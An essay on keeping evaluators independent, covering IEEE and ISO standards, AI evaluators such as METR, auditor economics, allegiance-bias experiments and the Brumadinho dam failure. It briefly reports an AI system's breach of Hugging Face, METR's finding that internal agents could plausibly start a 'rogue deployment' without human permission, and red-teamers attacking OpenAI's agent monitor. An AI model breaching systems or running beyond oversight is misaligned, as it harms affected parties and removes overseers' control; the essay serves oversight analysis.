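# Keeping evaluators independent in AI and safety-critical testing

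## What independence means for an evaluator, and who evaluates AI

An evaluator is a person or body that tests, audits, inspects or reviews a product or an organisation and reports on its safety. Aircraft, reactors, medical devices, company accounts and mine-waste dams have long had evaluators, and since about 2023 the most capable AI systems have had them too. An evaluator learns little without the help of the organisation it examines, which holds the documents, controls access to the product, employs the people who know its weak points and, in many industries, pays for the evaluation. But the organisation stands to lose from a bad report, and the evaluator knows, even if nobody mentions it, that the organisation can cut access, shorten the schedule or hire somebody else next time.

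Engineers and standards bodies classify evaluations by who carries them out. In a first-party evaluation, the maker tests its own product. In a second-party evaluation, a customer or partner of the maker tests it, and in a third-party evaluation, a body separate from both does. These labels identify only the evaluator's employer, and independence depends on more than that. A third-party laboratory that earns most of its income from one manufacturer may be under more pressure than a first-party safety department if project managers cannot dismiss the department's head.

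Auditors of company accounts therefore also distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An evaluator is independent in fact if its judgement is free of pressure, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see it as free. An evaluator can be one without being the other. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, investigated an OpenAI system's breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined only after the investigation ended. Nothing here suggests that anyone distorted a finding, but the connection gives a hostile reader a reason to discount one. AI companies and safety officials answer,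 correctly, that the research community has always been small and close-knit, but this does not remove the problem.

### Three kinds of independence in software testing

Software engineering has more exact terms for independence. The engineers' association IEEE publishes standard 1012 on verification and validation, which means checking whether software meets its requirements and whether it does what its users need. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) also covers hardware and whole systems. The definitions below come from an annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005), which splits independence into three parts.

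Technical independence means the testers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem it is supposed to solve. They use their own tools, or first check any shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the software.

Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme managers is responsible for the testing. The testers decide what to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the developers and programme managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

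Financial independence puts the testing budget under the control of an organisation outside the development group, so that nobody can divert the money before the tests are finished. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observed that large software changes made under a critical deadline call for more independent checking, but that critical deadlines combined with tight budgets can push managers to buy less of it.

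IEEE then described five common arrangements. Suppose a city's transit authority orders train-braking software from a firm, and testers check the code. In the *classical* form, the authority itself hires and pays the testers, who come from a second company. This keeps all three kinds of independence intact, and regulations generally require it where a failure could kill people.

Suppose the authority is short of time and hands the whole project to a prime contractor, which picks both the programmers and the testers. In this *modified* form, the testers still reach their own view of the software and have a separate budget, but they report to a company that does some or all of the development. IEEE considered this form appropriate for software one level less critical.

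The authority might instead keep the testing contract but have the testers work in the software firm's office, where they read unfinished work, sit in on design reviews and report faults immediately. This *integrated* form makes testing faster, but the testers risk losing some of their fresh viewpoint, since people who hear a design explained every week may come to share its assumptions.

In the *internal* form, the firm tests with its own staff, preferably people who did not write the code. They know the system well, but they share the tools and assumptions that hid errors from their colleagues. They also feel pressure from those colleagues and depend on a budget that the development group can take money from when the project runs late. Finally, in the *embedded* form, the firm places its testers in the project team itself. Their job narrows to checking that the programmers followed procedure,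 and it does not include reassessing the design or running independent tests.

| Form | Technical independence | Managerial independence | Financial independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | rigorous | rigorous | rigorous |
| Modified | rigorous | conditional | rigorous |
| Integrated | conditional | rigorous | rigorous |
| Internal | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Embedded | minimal | minimal | minimal |

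The ratings are IEEE's own, and the financial rating of the modified form looks too high. A separate budget protects the testers until the job ends, but the prime contractor chose them and will also choose the testers for the next job.

In the debate over AI, an "embedded" evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer for weeks or longer. In October 2026, for example, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In IEEE's terms, this arrangement is closest to the integrated form rather than the embedded one, because the two testers were never on OpenAI's development staff.

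The scheme is harder to apply to AI. The transit authority wants to know whether its brakes are safe, can pay to find out, and can refuse delivery. A company that builds a leading AI model may have many millions of customers, but none of them is in that position. The people who would bear the risk do not commission the tests, so evaluators have no obvious source of managerial and financial independence from the developer unless a government or a donor provides one.

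### Inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020

Bodies that inspect installations, products and vehicles work to a different standard, ISO/IEC 17020. Its 2012 edition had three categories. A type A body was a third party with no stake in the items it inspected. A type B body was a separate unit of a larger organisation and inspected only for that organisation. A type C body also belonged to an organisation with a stake in such items, but could sell inspections to others. The third edition appeared in March 2026. According to ISO (2026), its main change was to reduce the categories to two, type A and "type non-A", to remove ambiguity. The older letters will stay in use for a while, since INAB, Ireland's accreditation body, gives inspection bodies until March 2029 to change over.

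According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, neither the inspectors in a type A body nor the legal entity they belong to may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items they inspect, or similar competing items. Common ownership, shared board appointees or a shared chain of command with a company that does any of this also disqualifies a body from type A if the link could influence the outcome of an inspection. So does a contract that gives such a company control.

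A non-A body faces lighter demands. Its parent organisation must separate responsibility for inspection from its other work, and the same person may not both build and inspect an item unless the inspection scheme's rules explicitly allow it. CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026) points out that the new edition also separates independence from impartiality. Every inspection body must be impartial, whatever its type.

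Even type A status leaves room for two pressures that matter a great deal in AI. The first is payment by the manufacturer. The listed ties concern ownership, trade and control, so only a general duty not to let commercial or financial pressure compromise impartiality covers an ordinary inspection fee. The second is confidentiality, which can leave a body unable to warn anyone even if it fully meets the formal test of independence. NATA reproduces a clause requiring the inspection body to keep what it learns confidential, except for what the client has already published or agrees to release, and to tell the client in advance what it intends to make public.

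### Who evaluates AI

Most testing of AI models is first-party. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, describes a process in which internal teams first assess whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, and then whether the safeguards are good enough. The Forum says outsiders complement this work rather than replace it. They may confirm the developer's results by repeating tests or reviewing the reasoning, test the same claims with their own methods, or provide expertise and extra labour that the developer lacks. Outsiders who provide extra labour are third parties because they work for a different employer, but their role is closer to that of a contractor. The Forum also concedes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

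The best-known nonprofit is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts substantial free use of their models. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive their users and developers or pursue hidden goals. Transluce, an American nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave and what happens inside them. SecureBio, another American nonprofit, measures how much models could help someone cause a biological disaster.

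Two governments run their own evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has built up a large testing team since November 2023. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute gave the removal of "real or perceived conflicts" as one reason for third-party testing, and considered the science too young for such tests to certify a system as safe. It also described the evaluator as both a check on companies' claims and a "constructive partner" to the companies, roles that are harder to combine when the results are bad.

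The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. It too began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its focus to standards and national security. The Next Web reported that it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public never saw. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can examine the underlying model. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the center early access to new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

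### From informal tests to the White House accord

Early tests by outsiders were limited. In 2023 the team that became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before release. OpenAI gave it several early versions but not the final one, and did not let it fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out hidden abilities. The press and public sometimes called such tests audits, but METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Its staff had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, and neither company had formally committed to considering the findings when deciding on release. The British institute began testing in the same period, and in its first year it published results on four large language models and carried out several tests before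 release.

In a larger exercise from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one highly robust against efforts to shut it down.

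Under a new arrangement, none of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. But each could remove non-public information about itself, or leave the pilot partway through without anyone announcing it. METR also said that its work relies on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced its judgement calls. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful evaluator might leave out such claims anyway, so readers can't tell which omissions were made to protect the relationship.

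By September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the debate had shifted to who should evaluate AI for the whole industry. Curi reported that the White House preferred the industry to police itself, and that some officials and executives thought the existing evaluators were too closely tied to the companies. OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents, with third-party auditors for the more complex cases. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. These laboratories would understand the technology, but they would not meet the type A independence requirements of ISO/IEC 17020 because they make competing products.

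On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They promised to put "robust internal controls" on their models, to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether those controls function, and to set up a board committee to consider the reports of internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They also promised to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

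Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), although the text calls for an outside auditor. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps in the accord. The text left open the possibility that these steps could later become law.

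*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that came in December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first compliance review by an independent committee of its board. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. Each company will choose and hire its own auditor, which will send its reports to a committee of the company's board.

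## Work out what bad news would cost the evaluator

Pressure can distort an evaluator's report in two ways, and a safeguard against one may not work against the other. An evaluator who finds a fault may deliberately soften the report out of self-interest, having foreseen the consequences of reporting it. Unconscious bias may also lead an evaluator to honestly see a smaller fault than a neutral person would. Fines and inspections can change a deliberate choice, but they cannot deter people from a bias they do not know they have.

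### Future fees as a stake

In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), the economist Linda DeAngelo split the quality of a company audit into two probabilities, the chance that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounts and the chance that it reports a breach it has discovered. She treated the chance of reporting as the measure of independence.

Money the auditor has not yet earned can reduce that chance. A new auditor spends its first year learning the client's business, and a client that changes auditors bears the cost of teaching the new one. Both costs protect the incumbent from competitors, so in later years it can charge more than the work costs it. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent. Auditors compete for it in advance, sometimes by bidding below cost for the first year. Regulators suspected that these low bids compromised auditors, but DeAngelo argued that the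 first-year loss cannot influence an auditor because the money is already spent. The future surplus can influence the auditor because the client can end it by hiring someone else.

An auditor with many clients also has something to lose by staying silent. If it hides a fault for one client and the truth comes out, the others may leave because investors no longer trust its signature, and the auditor would lose the surpluses it earns from them. DeAngelo concluded that, other things being equal, large audit firms should be more independent than small ones.

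One reason to doubt this is that the person who decides what goes into the report is often a partner in a local office, whose career may depend on one client even if the firm has thousands. However, Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite earlier research in which auditors reported more conservatively on clients that were large for the office. A plausible explanation is that the largest clients also lead to the largest lawsuits when they collapse, so the auditor's legal risk grows along with the fees. In the long run, McLennan and Park expected the continuing growth of the biggest audit firms to undermine reputation as a check on auditors, and they knew of no proposed reform that would prevent this.

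### What the other side can offer

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) approached the problem from the position of an owner who needs a supervisor to watch the agent doing the work. Output depends on the agent's effort and on how favourable conditions are, but the owner sees only the output. When conditions are good, the agent can work less, produce an acceptable amount and blame bad conditions. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions and can either hand it over or pretend to have found nothing, but cannot forge proof.

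The agent will pay up to the amount it gains from concealment to keep the supervisor quiet. The owner can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor at least as much to hand over the proof as the agent would pay to hide it, or by rewriting the agent's contract so that the agent gains less from concealment. Both cost the owner something, so a supervisor who might collude is worth less to the owner than one who would not.

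Tirole's model shows why the fee is a poor guide to the pressure on an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million from a manufacturer, and a critical report would delay a product and cost the manufacturer $200 million. The manufacturer could spend many times the fee to avoid that report and still save money. Instead of cash, it could offer a consulting contract or the prospect of a senior job. The evaluator could comply just by leaving something out of the report, without inventing anything.

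### A condition for candour

A simple inequality, which appears in neither paper, captures most of the calculation. Suppose the evaluator has found a serious fault. Let *V* be the present value of its future business with the client, and *d* the fall in its chance of keeping that business if it reports the fault. Let *p* be the chance that a false report comes to light, and *L* what the evaluator would then lose. Reporting costs *d × V* on average and hiding the fault costs *p × L*. Leaving conscience aside, candour pays if

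*p × L > d × V*

For a client worth $2 million a year for ten years, *V* is about $12.3 million at a 10% annual discount rate. If a bad report cuts the chance of keeping the client from 90% to 50%, *d* is 0.4 and candour costs the evaluator $4.9 million on average. If only one false report in twenty comes to light, *p* is 0.05 and *L* must exceed about $98 million for candour to be the better choice. If one in five comes to light, the threshold falls to about $25 million. If the client has no influence over who evaluates it next, *d* is zero and any risk of exposure makes candour the better choice.

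The $2 million should be what the evaluator would actually lose, which may be much less than the fee. If other customers are waiting and the evaluator could move the same staff to their work, it might end up only $400,000 a year worse off. *V* would then drop to about $2.5 million and, with *p* at 0.05, the threshold for *L* would drop to about $20 million.

Two things limit how far heavy penalties can help satisfy the inequality. First, an evaluator cannot lose more than it has. A firm worth $20 million in total would need about a one-in-four chance of exposure before accepting the $4.9 million loss became cheaper, however large the fine on paper. Second, exposure tends to come late. If it comes five years after the report, discounting at the same 10% raises the required penalty from $98 million to about $158 million. Better detection and less client control over rehiring do not depend on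 how much the evaluator owns.

### When the stake is access

The same arithmetic applies to a nonprofit such as METR, which takes no money from AI companies, because *V* can consist of things other than fees. Dividing both sides of the inequality by *p × V* gives a condition that doesn't depend on dollars. Candour is in the evaluator's interest if *L/V > d/p*. In the first auditing example *d/p* is 8, so the evaluator's loss from exposure has to be more than eight times what the relationship is worth to it, in whatever terms it measures worth.

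An AI evaluator's relationship with a developer gives it access to unreleased models and internal documents, free use of models or computing power, and standing with donors and governments as one of the few organisations that developers let in. A developer can take some of this away without expelling the evaluator, by offering a later model version, fewer documents or a week less for testing, and each of these is a partial loss of *V*.

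| Quantity | Audit firm that its client pays | AI nonprofit that depends on access |
|---|---|---|
| *V*, value of the relationship | surplus on future audits and other work | unreleased models, documents, computing credits, standing |
| *d*, effect of bad news on it | client hires another firm | developer gives less access, or none |
| *p*, chance of exposure | inspections, bankruptcies, lawsuits | leaks, a second evaluator, an accident after release |
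| *L*, loss on exposure | fines, damages, other clients | trust of donors, governments and readers |

DeAngelo's deposit is weaker for AI evaluators. An audit firm's other clients leave it after a scandal because they need a signature that investors believe. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its safety reports would have the same reason to drop a discredited evaluator, but a developer that wants only a favourable report would not. Suppose a nonprofit works with four developers, values each relationship equally, and would lose all four if it emerged that it had buried a finding. Then *L* is four times *V*, and with *d* at 0.4 candour is the better choice once the chance of exposure passes 10%. If the other three developers kept working with it and the nonprofit lost only donations worth as much to it as one relationship, the threshold would be 40%.

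The chance of exposure is probably low, because much of the evidence is secret. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls it "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an accusation, when a report's conclusions rest on facts it does not state. Such reports let a developer show an evaluator secrets it would never publish, but readers cannot check whether the conclusions follow.

A commenter on Shlegeris's post compared the evaluators' position to having a sibling who confides in you only as long as you never tell your parents, and brought up Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning but said Redwood mostly didn't face it, because losing its official relationships with the developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood therefore has a low *V*. An organisation that only tests unreleased models would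 have a higher one, because losing those relationships could threaten its existence.

Evaluators can also try to lower *d* by penalizing developers that shut them out, for instance with a bad score. But Shlegeris reports that when AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard of developers, initially rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about it, some people at Google DeepMind considered the scorecard less credible. If the evaluator instead publishes its best guess, a company with something to hide does better by disclosing nothing.

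Alarming findings may not be bad news for the evaluator or the developer. Leicht's essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, from the period of OpenAI's o1 model, argued that evaluators have reasons to produce alarming results about what models can do. These results attract press and social media attention, and they can suit developers too, since a model that is frighteningly good at hacking or planning is evidently powerful. Leicht also observed that many evaluation organisations share funders with the groups that lobby for mandatory evaluations. A finding of dangerous ability might therefore do an evaluator no harm, even if it would be harmed a great deal by reporting that a developer's safeguards or security are poor. This means a record of publishing alarming results does not necessarily show that an evaluator can publish results that embarrass a developer.

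The inequality also needs working out for individuals. A researcher who hopes to join a developer in two years has a personal *V* that the evaluator's funding does not reduce.

### Bias without calculation

Experiments suggest that the side evaluators work for affects what they think they have found. The discussion so far has assumed that they know what they have found and decide whether to report it.

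Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this on 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts first received free training in two widely used risk instruments. About three weeks later they returned to score offenders' case files at $100 a file, and a lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes. The lawyer told some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence. The researchers had assigned the sides at random and all the experts scored the same set of old cases, so the two groups' scores should have differed only by chance.

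One instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, is scored out of 40 and requires judgements such as whether someone is superficially charming. On the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as in a trial. The prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, compared with less than 3% expected from measurement error. The largest gap between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores were normally distributed, this would put the average expert on one side above about 80% of those on the other. The second instrument, the Static-99R, requires less judgement, and the effect was smaller, reaching statistical significance in only one of four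 cases, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013).

The scores overlapped a great deal. In one case the prosecution's experts gave anything from about 12 to 35 points, and the defence's from about 17 to 34. The bias appeared only in the averages, so nobody could have picked out a biased report by reading it. Finding it in practice takes enough back-checks, in which a second evaluator repeats part of the work, to show a consistent tilt. The researchers also couldn't find any trait that distinguished the experts who had shifted. The experts themselves always suspected other people. Those in public institutions suspected private practitioners, and experienced assessors suspected beginners. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, called this a "blind spot".

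The lawyer also hinted at future work if the consultation went well, so some of the experts may have skewed their scores on purpose. The experiment does not fully separate this from unintended bias.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) came closer to separating them. Its first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that an outside investor had hired them. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The two groups' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. Valuing the item before seeing the company's figure, rather than after,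 did not reduce the effect.

In the second experiment, 112 paid volunteers in groups of four negotiated the sale of a fictitious company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each. After reporting to their principals, the agents gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if the estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Although the bonus gave the agents a reason to drop their side's view, the sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

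Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, some received a share of the result, and some could hope for further business from their principal. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private estimates. The flat-fee agents gained nothing by pleasing their principal, which corresponds to *d* = 0 in the inequality, but they still favoured the principal. Agents who hoped for more business were less likely to endorse the principal's figure unchanged (17%, against about half of the others). Most of the changes they proposed, though, made the figure more extreme in the principal's favour.

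In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, but how well the agents knew their principals varied. The gap between the sides appeared again, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their principals were somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

| Experiment | Who judged | Difference between sides | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
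| Murrie and colleagues | 108 forensic experts | about 3 points out of 40 | up to 0.85 |
| Moore and colleagues, auditors | 130 auditors | 29% against 21% approval | about 0.4 |
| Moore and colleagues, pay | 56 agents | $17.6m against $9.8m | about 1.2 |
| Moore and colleagues, closeness | 56 agents | $16.5m against $11.3m | about 1.0 |

The last column for Moore and colleagues follows from their published averages and spreads.

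### Why good intentions and disclosure fall short

Well-meaning evaluators can correct only the bias they notice. Agents in the second experiment suspected themselves of some bias but badly misjudged its size. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their private estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that they had come within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% had. Moore and colleagues think that arguing for one side makes that side's reasons easier to recall later, when the same person tries to be neutral. If so, bias enters while the evaluator is gathering and weighing evidence, and reporting the conclusion honestly doesn't remove it.

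Professional codes mostly forbid people from letting a conflict of interest influence them. Both these rules and legal penalties rely on people noticing that influence. Legal penalties are also distant and unlikely, while pressure from the client is immediate. The influence may build up over a career. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) used a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not realise how compromised they have become.

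More careful reasoning has not helped much either. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 159 psychologists and psychology students judged whether an allegation of child abuse was credible. Half used a method from intelligence analysis that sets every piece of evidence against every rival explanation in a grid. Participants' final ratings did not differ by which side had hired them, but those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the allegation than those on the accuser's side did. Using the grid did not significantly change this difference in weighting, though the sample was smaller than planned and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The paper also cites an earlier study in which letters from opposing sides produced no allegiance effect, so the bias does not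 always appear.

Disclosure tells readers that a tie exists, but it doesn't remove any bias from the evaluator's judgement. Readers still have to guess how much to correct for the tie, and the wide overlap in Murrie's scores suggests this is hard to do for any single report. Disclosure can also backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the money in a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they inflated their advice further, and the estimators did not discount it enough. Cain's doctoral dissertation covers disclosure's shortcomings at greater length. Disclosure is still useful because it lets outsiders object to an appointment, but it is a poor substitute for removing the tie.

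### What the laboratory leaves open

None of these participants risked a career or, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, faced punishment for fraud. The volunteers in the second and third experiments were mostly in their twenties and playing for a few dollars. Some researchers expect lawsuits and concern for reputation to push professionals back towards accuracy. Moore and colleagues reply that the opposing pressures would have to cancel exactly, which is unlikely when the pressure to favour the client is immediate and the penalty remote. Their argument is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it.

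The auditors were professionals, but their circumstances were unusual. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. They rejected nearly three-quarters of the accounts they were given, whereas auditors in practice approve the vast majority. Their wariness might have reduced the effect, in which case it would be larger among ordinary auditors. It is equally possible that the effect would be smaller in a real audit, where colleagues review the file and the auditor signs off at the end.

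Murrie's team thought their experiment understated the problem, because real experts spend weeks with the lawyers who hire them and can choose whom to interview. Court records are consistent with this. *Investigating the Role of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised in United States Case Law*, by DeMatteo, Edens and colleagues, found that prosecution experts in the cases it examined scored offenders an average of seven points higher than defence experts, more than twice the gap in the experiment. These experts did have reputations at stake, and could expect opposing lawyers to question their scores.

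But real lawyers do not pick experts at random, and experts do not accept every case. Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists for *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* and found that the more strongly they opposed the death penalty, the more willing they were to work for the defence in capital cases. Some of the seven points therefore probably reflects who took the job. Separating this selection effect from the client's influence outside the laboratory requires an experiment on working evaluators, such as the one run with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. The distinction hardly matters to a client that wants a favourable report and is free to choose its evaluator, because it can hire one who already agrees with it.

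## Decide who chooses the evaluator

A client that chooses its own evaluator can get an overly favorable report even if every evaluator is honest and none cares about future fees. The client can ask several evaluators and publish the report it likes best, a practice accountants call opinion shopping.

### How honest reports produce an inflated score

The financial crisis exposed many high credit ratings as wrong. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) models how sellers shop for favourable ratings. In the model, the seller of a financial asset asks several agencies to rate it. Each agency makes an honest estimate, which may be too high or too low but is right on average. The seller sees the estimates and discloses only the most favourable. Investors take that rating at face value, without allowing for the ones they never saw.

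Suppose a product's true safety score is 65 and it needs 70 to pass. Three evaluators test it independently, and each is equally likely to report 55, 65 or 75. Any one evaluator would wrongly pass the product a third of the time. Together, the three can produce 27 equally likely combinations of reports. The highest score is 75 in 19 of these, 65 in seven and 55 in one. If the client publishes only the highest score, the product therefore passes 70% of the time, and the average published score is 71.7. If the client had to publish all three reports and the result depended on their average, the product would pass only 15% of the time.

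Readers could correct for this if they knew how many evaluators the client had asked. On average, the best of three reports is 6.7 points too high, and the best of ten is 9.8. Someone who sees only one report doesn't know whether to correct the score or by how much.

The inflation also depends on how much honest evaluators disagree. If they could report only 63, 65 or 67, the best of three would average 66.3 and the product would never pass. Skreta and Veldkamp found that sellers had little reason to shop for ratings when assets were simple, and more reason when assets were complex enough for ratings to differ. Competition among agencies made the bias worse because it gave sellers more estimates to choose from. The bias was smaller when investors commissioned the ratings, but then there might be nobody willing to pay for them. Tests of advanced AI are closer to the complex case, because evaluators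 have few standard methods and two competent teams can reach different results on the same model.

The client in the example has to pay for three evaluations because it cannot predict which one will be favourable. If it knows that one evaluator always reports 75, it can hire that one and pass every time. Forcing it to publish every report it commissions would not help, because it would commission only one. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro added agencies that may inflate ratings to win business, and investors, only some of whom are trusting. They too found that competition could make the market work less well by making it easier to shop for ratings. They proposed making sellers pay before they see a rating and making every rating public.

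Companies seem to shop for auditors. Clive Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, estimated what opinions British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditor. He concluded that they would have received unfavourable opinions more often. This evidence is indirect, since nobody can observe the audit that did not take place.

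### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron-ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. The victims' families count 272 because two of the women were pregnant. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection firm, had declared the dam stable four months before the collapse.

The danger was liquefaction, in which waste that has behaved like a solid suddenly flows like a liquid. A dam's safety factor is its strength divided by the load on it, so a dam at 1.0 is on the point of failing. In 2018 TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for the case in which water cannot drain from the waste quickly enough. Brazilian investigators compared this with the minimum of 1.3 that a panel of outside experts had recommended to Vale the year before.

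Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* reported that, according to prosecutors, another firm had already refused to vouch for the dam's safety. After the refusal by Tractebel, a subsidiary of the French energy company Engie, Vale told the firm its regular inspections would no longer be needed, citing "divergences" over the criteria for judging safety, and relied on TÜV SÜD instead. The prosecutors cited unnamed witnesses. The BBC's *Brazil dam* reported that Vale had dismissed two firms after they refused to sign.

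On 13 May 2018, one of TÜV SÜD's staff in Brazil wrote that their liquefaction study was nearly finished and that everything suggested the dam would not pass. In the same exchange, Makoto Namba, one of the firm's engineers, predicted that Vale would pressure them, as it always did, and ask whether they would sign if the dam did not pass. Two days later, a colleague wrote that the results left them "in a very vulnerable position".

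Investigators told the BBC that the firm got round the problem by changing its method of certification and attaching conditions to the certificate. One condition, which a mining area was unlikely to meet, was that nobody set off explosions around the site. In November, after the declaration had gone to Vale, an employee wrote that the dam "has a liquefaction problem".

Money was part of the pressure on TÜV SÜD, which had contracts worth €4 million with Vale at and around the site, including one to study liquefaction at the same dam and propose solutions. There is some evidence that its inspectors worried about losing work. The €4 million was well under 1% of the group's annual revenue of about €2.5 billion, but it mattered much more to the São Paulo consultancy that TÜV SÜD had bought in 2013 to enter the Brazilian market. Vale could also replace its evaluators, and Tractebel lost the job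 when it refused to give way. The final certificate did not mention that refusal.

TÜV SÜD responded that its declaration described the dam's condition when it sent the document to Vale. Its chief executive, Axel Stepken, said soon after the collapse that nobody yet knew the cause, and suggested that heavy equipment or detonations might have disturbed the dam since September. Two later investigations agreed that the dam had liquefied but disagreed on the trigger. A panel that Vale's lawyers commissioned blamed slow deformation and heavy rain, while CIMNE, a Spanish research centre, pointed to drilling under way that day, and the dam's safety factor of 1.09 left little margin for any of these.

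In March 2019, TÜV SÜD wrote to Vale that it could not confirm the stability of nine dams at other sites because its calculations had used "optimistic choices of parameters". It then stopped assessing dams altogether, according to Engineering News' *TÜV SÜD pulls out of dam safety checks after Brazil disaster*.

The courts have moved slowly since January 2020, when prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide. Vale's former president, Fábio Schvartsman, later won his removal from the case, but on 2 June 2026 a panel of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reversed this by a majority, finding at least minimal evidence against him (Estado de Minas, 2026, *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre*). Later that month the court took up requests that could invalidate the criminal case (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho*). A Munich court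 is to hear the engineers who certified the dam, and their testimony may clarify TÜV SÜD's role (Nascimento, 2026, *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*).

### Building control in England after Grenfell

In England, the Building Act 1984 gave building developers a similar choice. They could use either the local council or a private "approved inspector" for building control, which means checking that plans and construction work comply with the building regulations. Councils and approved inspectors came to compete for customers.

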